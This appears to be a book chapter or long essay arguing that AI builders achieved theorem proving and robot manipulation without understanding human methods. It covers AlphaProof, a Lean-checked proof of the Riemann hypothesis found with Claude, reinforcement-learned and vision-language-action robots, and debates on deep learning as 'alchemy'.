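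The reward depends on Lean. When Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to propose the steps that led to it. Each step subtracts a point from the reward, so the network also learns to prefer short proofs. The improved network then solves some problems that the earlier one could not, and those solutions become new training material. No human has to supply a proof of any of these problems.

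If a problem is still too hard, AlphaProof trains on variants of it. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of them, such as special cases, generalisations and facts that might help, and the system goes through the same cycle of search and training on these. A defender of premise 1 can point out that mathematicians also work on variants of a hard problem, as George Pólya recommended in *How to Solve It* in 1945. So DeepMind's researchers were using some of what people know about finding proofs. But Pólya's advice does not specify which variant will help or how to use it, and AlphaProof had to learn that from its own successes.

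DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved, and a companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points, which would have earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold. They solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each.

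In 2025 experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limits and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They wrote their answers in ordinary English, so human markers had to read them. The start-up Harmonic also solved five, with proofs that Lean had checked. A proof checker was therefore no longer essential at this level, because people could check a few pages of argument themselves, though they could not have checked the proofs that came in 2026.

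### What a perfect judge can replace

Suppose that a program's attempts to prove some theorem are correct only once in 1,000 times, and that the checker never errs. The probability that 5,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3 per cent. The checker picks out the correct proof, so the user gets a reliable result from a source that is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. Without the checker, the user would have a pile of 5,000 attempts, with about five good ones somewhere in it.

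To set this up, the builders need the logicians' account of a valid proof, as the builders of the Logic Theorist did, but no account of what makes somebody think of one. (A judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers is another matter.)

But the calculation starts from a success rate of one in 1,000, and for a hard theorem that rate is difficult to reach. Suppose a proof has 30 steps and a single wrong choice ruins the attempt. If the program chooses correctly one time in ten, a whole attempt succeeds once in 10³⁰, and a computer making a million attempts a second would need about two million times the age of the universe. With the same perfect checker, a program that chooses correctly eight times in ten has a 0.8³⁰ chance of success, or about one in 800, and 5,000 attempts will almost certainly be enough.

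The checker also doesn't give much guidance during the search. Most valid steps lead nowhere, which was Turing's point about brilliant and footling reasoners. Lean confirms that a step is valid but not that it brings the proof closer, so it provides nothing like the click that told the thief each wheel of the combination lock was in the right position. AlphaProof gets its guidance from the network's estimate of how many steps remain, which the network learned to make from successful proofs. The attempts must also be reasonably independent, because 5,000 attempts are no better than one if the network never proposes the one idea a proof needs.

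A perfect proof checker let the builders train a working substitute for the mathematician's intuition without knowing how that intuition works.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, then for any x from 2,657 upwards the error in that estimate is less than √x ln x / 8π, which for a million is about 550.

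By August 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. Anthropic says the attempt produced a smaller result about the zeros as an unintended by-product. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that this result raised the best lower bound on a closely related question from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, and that Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis.

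On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this is probably more than all the Lean that people had ever written. A prose version existed, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it ran to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said it was over 250,000 pages, but later said that was a joke.

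The ideas came from several places. In 1969 the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove cases of an easier analogue of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, he built an auxiliary polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as ten zeros, there are at most 100 solutions. To get the repeats, Stepanov made the polynomial's derivatives zero at each solution too. This step had no known counterpart for whole numbers, because nobody knew what it would mean to differentiate one.

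Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got round this. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a "Stepanov determinant", to 16 November. Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two ideas from a simplified problem, and that he guided them to the matching situation in the real one. This led them to chains of theta lifts, a standard construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each link serves the same purpose as one repeat in Stepanov's polynomial. Claude proposed the length of the chain, which was √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, or a thousand links when X is a million. From there, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

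The machine did not do this alone, as a defender of premise 1 may point out. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a comparison with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. But Alpöge contributed knowledge of number theory, which is not an account of how mathematicians think, and he released the proof before he fully understood the mathematics in it.

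The announced proof, as readers have mapped it so far, is simpler than its length suggests. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), nearly all the difficulty lies in one estimate. The theta lifts and other tools are used to show that a certain sum over primes stays below a bound only slightly higher than √x for all x from Y to Y^(3/2), for instance from 10,000 to 1,000,000. There are such ranges arbitrarily far out. A more familiar argument then shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would conflict with that bound, so there are no such zeros. A symmetry that Riemann knew also rules out zeros with real part less than 1/2, since a zero with real part 0.3, for example, would have a partner with real part 0.7.

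### Checking what nobody can read

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had checked four things, matching the questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days earlier for any such proof. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, which was easy because Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a version that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement, which guards against a file that redefines some term to make "the Riemann hypothesis" trivial. Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false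 proof if set theory is sound.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own tests. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the theorems use.

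On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length. A longer version, meant to be readable, has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein checked the compact version with six checkers, and all of them accepted it.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. For now, mathematicians can read Masullo's draft but cannot rely on it, and they have barely begun to read the proof Alpöge announced, which they can rely on.

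### Establishing and explaining

If two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer can prove this by checking every arrangement. A better argument uses the colours of the squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. Lean would accept either proof, but the one about colours also explains why the theorem is true, and anyone who understands it can see that removing any other two squares of the same colour would have the same effect.

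The proofs of 2026 differ a good deal in how well people have digested them. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026), a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, ranked three results announced on 20 November on this basis. He put first a proof by Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, who had written it for people to read, with heavy use of AI. It shows that a smooth flow governed by the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in a finite time.

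On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the same question for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company put its results fully into Lean. But Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen have since shown that this Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A reader of the written argument is therefore not studying the reasoning that Lean checked. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. Their paper still needs work, but Tao finds its strategy broadly clear. They use a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and prove that an exact solution lies close to it. This describes how the breakdown happens, which gives a reader at least part of an explanation.

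The Riemann proof came last, because it existed only in Lean. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, that working through an ordinary paper should give a reader a deep understanding of why the result is true. Asked in effect whether the computer's verdict on the Riemann proof gave him that, he answered "Not yet". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes a blunter remark from Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

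Mathematicians have learned from it that the hypothesis is true, that something like Stepanov's method works for whole numbers, and which existing theories the proof draws on. The reason the crucial estimate holds is still mostly available only in the code. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with help from three AI systems, reduces the estimate to thirteen more familiar statements but does not prove any of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation of everything around the estimate and says that the key arithmetic bound is "not derived here".

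Tao had worried about this kind of outcome before any of these announcements. In a post on 3 September, Tao (2026) argued that the Navier–Stokes problem was valuable less for its applications, since engineers already simulate fluids well, than for the advances that work on it might produce. He thought a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of such advances. He has also distinguished a theorem's first proof from its "right proof". According to McBurnett, he wants mathematicians to give more credit for digesting proofs and less for being first.

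Buckmaster had called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede took up the comparison and asked whether AI might "solve" mathematics as people say it has solved chess. After the Riemann proof, they argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand and share. They observed that for most of history nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. This is premise 1 applied to single theorems, and it was a good generalisation until machines produced exceptions.

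Their other point is that mathematicians can check a readable proof themselves, without having to trust anyone. Losing this seems less serious, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the Lean checks, and dozens of people did so within a day. But a rerun gives them no insight, and training did not aim at insight either, at least in AlphaProof, which was rewarded for valid proofs with few steps. Brevity may help, as it does with the dominoes, and Sernau's version shows how much of the original was unnecessary, but a short proof can still contain many steps that appear without explanation.

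Theorem proving is therefore a strong counterexample to premise 1 as a general rule, but a much less direct one for explanations. Some of these proofs may contain new explanatory ideas that nobody has yet identified. Williams recalls Tao saying in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

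*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, August 2026) gives reasons to treat those two possibilities differently. Silvère Gangloff describes four ways in which mathematicians have created new concepts. They may turn a practice into an object of study, as Turing did in 1936 when he modelled a clerk following written rules. They may borrow from science, as Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai did when they took entropy from physics to classify abstract systems. They may need a new concept to solve a hard problem, as Évariste Galois did when he arrived at groups by asking which equations have solutions that can be written with roots. Or they may connect distant fields.

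Gangloff thinks current models are good at combining known methods and at searching for an object of a kind somebody has already named, such as a counterexample, but that these skills do not carry over to inventing a new kind of object. A program could score proposed concepts by how many theorems follow from them, but in his view somebody must first decide what sort of thing to propose. He thinks Turing's achievement was to see that a clerk's routine could be a mathematical object. He argues that if today's systems only recombine what they have learned, they cannot make such inventions however long they run, but he admits that whether they only recombine is an open question.

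His distinction is hard to apply even to his own examples, because entropy was already a century old when Kolmogorov borrowed it. It is even harder to apply to the Riemann proof. The proof looks like a combination because Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old, but the chain of √X lifts it uses in place of differentiating whole numbers might be a new kind of object. Number theorists will be better able to judge once someone has proved the estimate in a form they can follow.

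## 2018 to 2026: robots that learn to handle objects

A robot that practises by trial and error can damage itself and the things around it, while a theorem prover can fail thousands of times and waste only computing time. The robot also has nothing like Lean to check a grip before it lifts. Robots still lag well behind people at handling objects, as Moravec's remark about one-year-olds suggests they would. Handling objects is therefore the least complete of the three counterexamples to premise 1. Machines have part of the ability, and the two sides can disagree about why they lack the rest.

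### What physiologists know about hands

The hand has 27 bones, over 30 muscles and more than 17,000 touch receptors, according to *Age-related changes in hand function*. How the brain coordinates them is much less clear. *Characterization of Muscle Synergies During Activities of Daily Living Using Surface EMG* credits Bernstein with an influential hypothesis that the brain activates muscles in coordinated groups, called synergies, and so has fewer things to control.

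Experimenters have worked out parts of how people handle objects. Someone who lifts a full mug by its handle has to squeeze hard enough to stop it slipping and push in the right directions to keep it level. Wu and Santello (2023), in *Distinct sensorimotor mechanisms underlie the control of grasp and manipulation forces*, had people lift an object without letting it tilt, and measured these two forces separately. People set the squeeze in advance but adjusted the levelling force after the lift had begun. Setting a force in advance takes a prediction, and Marangon, Styrkowiec and Stoianov (2026), in *Neural mechanisms of sensory-motor integration in manual tasks*, describe a growing view that the brain predicts what its actions will feel like. Predictions improve with practice. Someone who mistakes an empty carton for a full one jerks it upwards, but lifts it smoothly the next time.

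These pieces don't yet make a full account of the human method, so an engineer would not know enough to copy it. Noll, Wu and Santello (2024), in *Dexterous manipulation*, write that how people coordinate their finger forces "is not well understood", partly because many earlier experiments used tasks that needed no dexterity. *Preventing visual feedback of the moving limb during grasping*, a 2026 brain-imaging study, says it is unclear even which brain areas control grasping of real objects when people cannot see their moving hand.

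### Practice in simulation

In 2018 Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI taught a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to any orientation they asked for (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*). Their system, Dactyl, used reinforcement learning and no human demonstrations. It did all its practice in a simulator, where dropping the block does no damage.

The judge was a reward that the engineers wrote. If d is the angle between the block's orientation and the goal, each step earned

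reward = d before − d after

If a movement took the block from 90 degrees off to 80, the program earned the difference between the two angles. If the next movement took it back to 90, the program lost the same amount, so rocking the block earned nothing. The program earned 5 more for reaching the goal and lost 20 for dropping the block. Lean only confirms that a step is valid, but this scoring also measures whether each step brings the goal closer. This is possible because the simulator always has the block's exact position.

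The simulator's physics was wrong in many details. For example, the simulator turned the finger joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls them with tendons. The engineers compensated by varying the physics from one practice session to the next. Objects and finger parts weighed anything from half to one and a half times their measured weight, friction varied by 30 per cent either way, and gravity changed a little. A program that works on all these simulated hands is more likely to work on the real one. Learning this way took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with three without the variation. The computers ran the 100 years in 50 hours.

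Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran ten trials on the real hand. They counted how many goals it reached in a row before it dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one goal or reached fifty. The median was 13 and the range was 1 to 50. A program trained without the random variation had a median of 0. The successful program also had a memory, which it seems to have used to estimate the block's size. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could predict from the program's internal state, with 80 per cent accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

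The program learned several grips that people use, without being told how to hold anything. For precise grips it usually used the little finger instead of the index finger, probably because the little finger of this robot hand has an extra joint. It had found a way of handling the block that suited the robot hand, and its builders did not need to know how people do it. But the skill was narrow. The hand managed only a few turns of a ball, and it kept breaking.

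Engineers still use this method, and they still have to write the reward function. In *DeXtreme* (2022), a similar project, the reward has separate penalties for fast-moving fingers and abrupt changes of command. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) runs 16,384 randomised simulations at once on a single processor and combines them with human demonstrations. It is much harder to write a reward for folding a shirt neatly than for turning a block, where the reward needs only an angle and a position. Cloth is also hard to simulate.

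### Copying an operator

A person can show the robot what to do instead. An operator drives the arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts a network to predict the operator's next movements from the images, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. Each prediction is scored against the recorded movement, but a person has usually decided which recordings are worth copying. Like the translators whose sentences trained Candide, operators supply finished examples and need not explain how they produced them.

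This can work with very little data if the task is narrow. In *PACT* (2026), a robot learned from 54 demonstrations to put a can on a tray. It succeeded in 17 of 18 trials with the can and tray in places it had been taught, and in 9 of 12 trials with them in new places.

Demonstrations from more operators can conflict. If half the operators steer round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise its average error may steer between the two paths and hit the cup. Training methods that predict a range of possible movements avoid some of these errors, but a large collection of demonstrations also contains clumsy and failed attempts, which the network may copy.

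### Models that see, read and move

A robot trained only on demonstrations also learns nothing about what they leave out. Google made RT-2, which it announced in July 2023, by taking a model already trained on text and images from the internet and training it further to control a robot. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains that RT-2 turned an instruction and a camera image into eight numbers, most of which gave the position and angle of the gripper and how far to open it. The robot moved a few inches, sent a new image and got new numbers. People had operated 13 robots for 17 months to record the more than 130,000 demonstrations used in this training. When told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot grabbed the can and moved it towards her photograph. She was in none of the demonstrations, but the model could combine the movements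 it had learned from them with what it had learned about her face from the internet.

Google called this a vision-language-action model, and most of the industry has adopted the design. A recent example is π0.7, from Physical Intelligence, a company that several Google roboticists helped to found. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with about five billion adjustable numbers that takes in an instruction, up to four camera views and the positions of the robot's joints. The network predicts the next 50 steps of the robot's movement, which take about a second on most of the company's robots, and makes a new prediction before those steps are finished.

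Bad demonstrations were also useful for training. People scored recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes, and the network received these labels during training. When the robot works, its operators request quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, adding poorer recordings improved the results if the network had the labels, but could make them worse if it didn't. The method therefore relies partly on people's ability to recognize a good fold on sight.

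Engineers did have to understand a good deal about robots. They use inverse kinematics, the geometry that turns a desired position of the gripper into angles for the joints. They also need a controller to bring each joint to its angle, and π0.7 uses one of the simplest, which follows a rule of this form:

force = P × (target angle − present angle) − D × speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't swing past. Engineers choose P and D. Dactyl's builders also had to model the hand, measure its joints and decide which errors in the simulator mattered. Neither robot would have worked without this knowledge of mechanics, control and simulation, which covers how to move a finger to a given place but not how to choose the place.

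### Measured results in 2026

In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although it had learned folding only on smaller, lighter robots. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time. It grasped the cloth from straight above, which suited the large arms, whereas operators of the small robots had often tilted the gripper. Ai and colleagues then asked ten of their most experienced operators to do the same task by remote control. The operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time.

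The model also followed instructions much better than its predecessors in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, in 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. Its success rate is often above 90 per cent on tasks from its training and between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much training data it is hard to tell which tasks are really new.

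Other laboratories report similar results. *LM-X* (2026) compared three models on seven real tasks with four robots, using the same demonstrations for all three models and 20 trials for each task. It reports a mean success rate of 73.5 per cent for its own model, against 50.7 for GR00T N1.7 and 36.4 for π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a score of 82.5 per cent for a robot on long tasks with unfamiliar objects, but this includes credit for partly finished tasks, and there were only ten trials per task.

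A different approach is to have a general-purpose model with no robot training control the robot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra on eight real robots, with written guidance from people but no demonstrations. The model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in two of four trials and failed all eleven attempts to insert a plug. Eleven failures are informative, because a robot with a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt would have only about a 4 per cent chance of failing all eleven.

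Some demonstrations look more impressive than these numbers. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model can tie knots and seal a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand. The announcement gives no success rates and describes human-level dexterity as a goal the company is still working towards.

People still handle objects much faster and more reliably than robots. On a humanoid robot, GPT-6-Astra took over an hour to pick up and drop an object in a single trial, and about 90 per cent of that time went on working out what to do. In a simulated kitchen, it correctly identified that an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for another 90 seconds and the egg charred. Specialised models are quicker, but one company that packs orders using Physical Intelligence's models still kept a team ready to step in remotely.

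### Understanding, or data, hardware and touch?

A defender of premise 1 can say that robots fall short because nobody understands how people handle objects. Another possible explanation is that robots lack suitable data, good hands or a sense of touch. Some of the experiments help to decide between these explanations, because they imply different results.

The trial with the ten operators is close to a direct test, because it put human brains in control of the robot's body. The operators did no better than the model. If the missing ingredient were whatever the brain does when people fold shirts, they should have had a clear advantage. They could probably have improved with practice on those arms, and shirt folding is only one task, so the result doesn't show that every robot failure is due to the body. But it does mean that we can't attribute all of the difference between a robot's folding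 and a person's bare-handed folding to a missing theory of the brain.

The variety and source of training data matter as well as the amount. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 got substantially worse at new tasks, while removing a random fifth did much less harm. Pei (2026), in the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, cites a comparison in which 10,000 hours of recordings from people wearing sensor gloves were more useful for training than two million hours of web video. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used over 100,000 hours of real robot movements and still succeeded only 57.4 per cent of the time on one demanding benchmark.

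π0.7 works from cameras and joint positions rather than touch, and Dactyl's builders did not use the hand's touch sensors because they were hard to simulate. People can manage without touch, but badly. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, volunteers with numbed fingers could still complete a manual task by watching their hands, but they took much longer. *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* (Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) describes three people who had permanently lost feeling in their arms, all of whom reported difficulty with everyday manual actions. The people in both studies still had whatever knowledge the brain uses to handle objects, so lack of touch may well account for part of the robots' clumsiness. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because people operating robots by remote control, without feeling anything,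 can often do tasks that a model cannot.

*PanTact* (2026) had a humanoid robot pick up a small object and then hug a bulky one. Programs that specified how the arms should be placed or where they should touch the load succeeded in 80 to 85 per cent of 20 trials, while one that specified only the position of the hands consistently failed. The engineers did have to notice that people hold a large box with their forearms as well as their hands. They then collected 100 demonstrations of this, but did not need a theory of how the brain arranges it.

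Hardware is improving. Pei reports that a hand with 22 independently driven joints now costs about $6,500, whereas the Shadow hand that OpenAI used costs over $100,000. But hands still fail under strain. During one of GPT-6-Astra's attempts to grasp an object, the finger joints stalled and heated to 62 °C, which ended the attempt.

The best evidence for the defender comes from the same robot. GPT-6-Astra failed all three attempts to grasp with its hands, then succeeded in all three after people wrote scripts for closing the fingers. Explicit human knowledge seems to have made the difference, although six trials are very few. If the scripts had no effect and three of the six attempts were going to succeed anyway, there would be a one in twenty chance that those three were the scripted ones. Demonstrations can apparently help in a similar way. In a simulated test of robot hands, the model reached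 87.3 per cent after studying recorded examples and with extra steps to correct its mistakes.

On balance, the second reading explains more of the results, but it doesn't exclude the first. Even so, a robot that folds shirts four times out of five counts against premise 1, because nobody has a full account of how people fold shirts. The defender can answer that robots have learned the parts of manipulation that need no understanding and will get stuck on the rest. That answer would be more convincing if the defender predicted where they will get stuck. In eight years, robots have gone from turning one block in a laboratory to folding laundry and tidying unfamiliar kitchens, without physiologists first completing their account of how people handle objects.

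One failure in the simulated home bears more directly on the creation of explanations than a dropped plug does. GPT-6-Astra kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, while the sink overflowed. A person would soon guess that the handle works some other way and try it. A follower of Deutsch might say that the machine could not conjecture how the tap worked, but that would be a lack of understanding in the machine, and premise 1 is about its builders. The same model did find a new approach in another case. When it could not see the mouth of a vase, it moved its free arm until the camera on that wrist had a clear view, then put the flower in. No demonstration had taught it to do this, and operators rarely do it because they can usually see the scene directly.

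## 2017 to 2026: how much the builders understood

The builders of AlphaProof, π0.7 and the large language models could describe their training procedures exactly and recognise success well enough for a program or a person to score it. But they had only partial accounts of how people do the same tasks, and they knew little about what a trained network does with its billions of numbers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

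Builders use even the training methods without understanding them well. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that people found today's methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

### Rahimi, LeCun and alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google told NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that the field had become alchemy. He was accepting a prize with Ben Recht for an older paper, and he used his speech to complain that researchers now relied on tricks that worked well but that hardly anybody understood.

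Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years because nobody could prove that training would find a good solution, although in practice it often did. He compared keeping to methods that already have a theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

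In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important and "speed us up". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn what experts like LeCun knew by feel, and said he was not asking for mathematics for its own sake. Neither man was defending premise 1, since Rahimi never denied that the tricks worked.

### Steam engines and aeroplanes

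LeCun gets the order of events right but leaves out how much the inventors knew. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Experimenters had known since the mid-1600s that air presses on things with great force.

In the 1760s James Watt was repairing a model of this engine at Glasgow University and measured how much steam it used. He found that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which the cold water had just cooled. His remedy was to condense the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder stayed hot. Watt did not know how much work a given amount of heat can do. Sadi Carnot made the first real progress on that in 1824, while still thinking of heat as a fluid. In its later form, his result says that an engine can turn at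 most this fraction of its heat into work:

1 − (temperature of the cold part) / (temperature of the hot part)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K), the efficiency limit is about 19 per cent. Watt's engines reached a few per cent, so with thermodynamics he could have worked out that they had plenty of room for improvement, and where it had to stop. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the laws of thermodynamics became apparent only after a long, confusing period of building and gradually improving engines.

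The Wright brothers started with a formula for lift that earlier experimenters had fitted to measurements:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × C

C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k was supposed to be 0.005 for pounds, square feet and miles per hour. For a wing of 300 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with C at 0.5, the lift is 300 pounds, enough to carry a glider and pilot weighing 240. But the Wrights' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. They built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 small wings, and concluded that k was nearer 0.0033. With that value, the same wing lifts only 198 pounds, too little to carry the glider and pilot. The brothers had no theory of why a curved wing produces lift. Mathematicians were only beginning to work one out, and the Wrights did not use it.

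People can build a machine before anyone has the theory behind it, but Watt and the Wrights could say what every part of their machines was for, and could often calculate what a change would do before they made it. Deutsch could fairly count Watt as support for his argument, because Watt improved the engine by first explaining why it wasted steam.

VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* reports an objection to LeCun from Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning. Gilbert said that earlier engineers built on natural science and so understood the underlying mechanisms, as the designers of a dam do. This overstates what engineers understood in the eighteenth century, when nobody knew what heat was. But he was right that there is a difference, because Watt could point to his condenser and explain it, while the builders of a language model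 can't point to the numbers that make "are" follow "keys" until somebody has done a good deal of research.

### The Bitter Lesson

LeCun argued that understanding can wait. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, went further and argued that trying to use it often does harm. He saw the same pattern repeat over 70 years of AI. Researchers build in their knowledge of how people play chess or hear words. This helps at first, but then progress slows, and eventually a general method that uses far more computing overtakes theirs. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing.

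His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. He writes that when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search, researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess "were not good losers" and complained that people didn't play that way. The same reversal came in Go 20 years later.

Sutton simplifies some of this history. Deep Blue scored positions using thousands of features, and chess masters helped its builders. In the speech competition of the 1970s, the only program that met the American government's target was Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, which used a hand-written grammar, though statistical methods won later.

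The best counterexample is convolution, which Sutton mentions himself. Networks for vision long relied on this method, in which a small filter slides across the whole picture. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 adjustable numbers, and the network uses the same 25 everywhere. Separate detectors at 10,000 positions would need 250,000. The designers could reuse the numbers because they knew that a cat in the corner of a picture looks like a cat in the middle. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection within days of Sutton's essay. Convolution also draws partly on physiologists' findings about the visual parts of the brain. But its advantage has weakened. Simon and colleagues cite comparisons in which transformers, which don't have this assumption about position built in, do about as well as convolutional networks when both get the same computing, data and training recipe.

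Proteins provide a similar case. DeepMind built a good deal of molecular geometry into the network of AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 predicted protein shapes far better than any earlier program. Its 2024 successor dropped much of that geometry and was more accurate. Built-in knowledge seems most valuable when data or computing power is scarce, which may be why it is still useful in robots.

Sutton's essay usually counts against premise 1, but Deutsch would agree with one passage. Sutton writes, "We want AI agents that can discover like we can", and he thinks that putting our discoveries into them makes it harder to see how discovering works. Deutsch made much the same complaint about the walking robot, that its knowledge came from the student. But Sutton thinks search and learning are the right kind of process for making discoveries, while Deutsch thinks a philosophical idea is still missing.

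### Addition on a circle

Understanding can also come later, when researchers analyse how a trained network works. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* with a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. This kind of addition subtracts 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more, so 100 + 50 makes 37.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. After about 1,400 passes through the data, the network had memorised the training sums, but it kept failing on the others for thousands more passes. At around 10,000 passes, it suddenly began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

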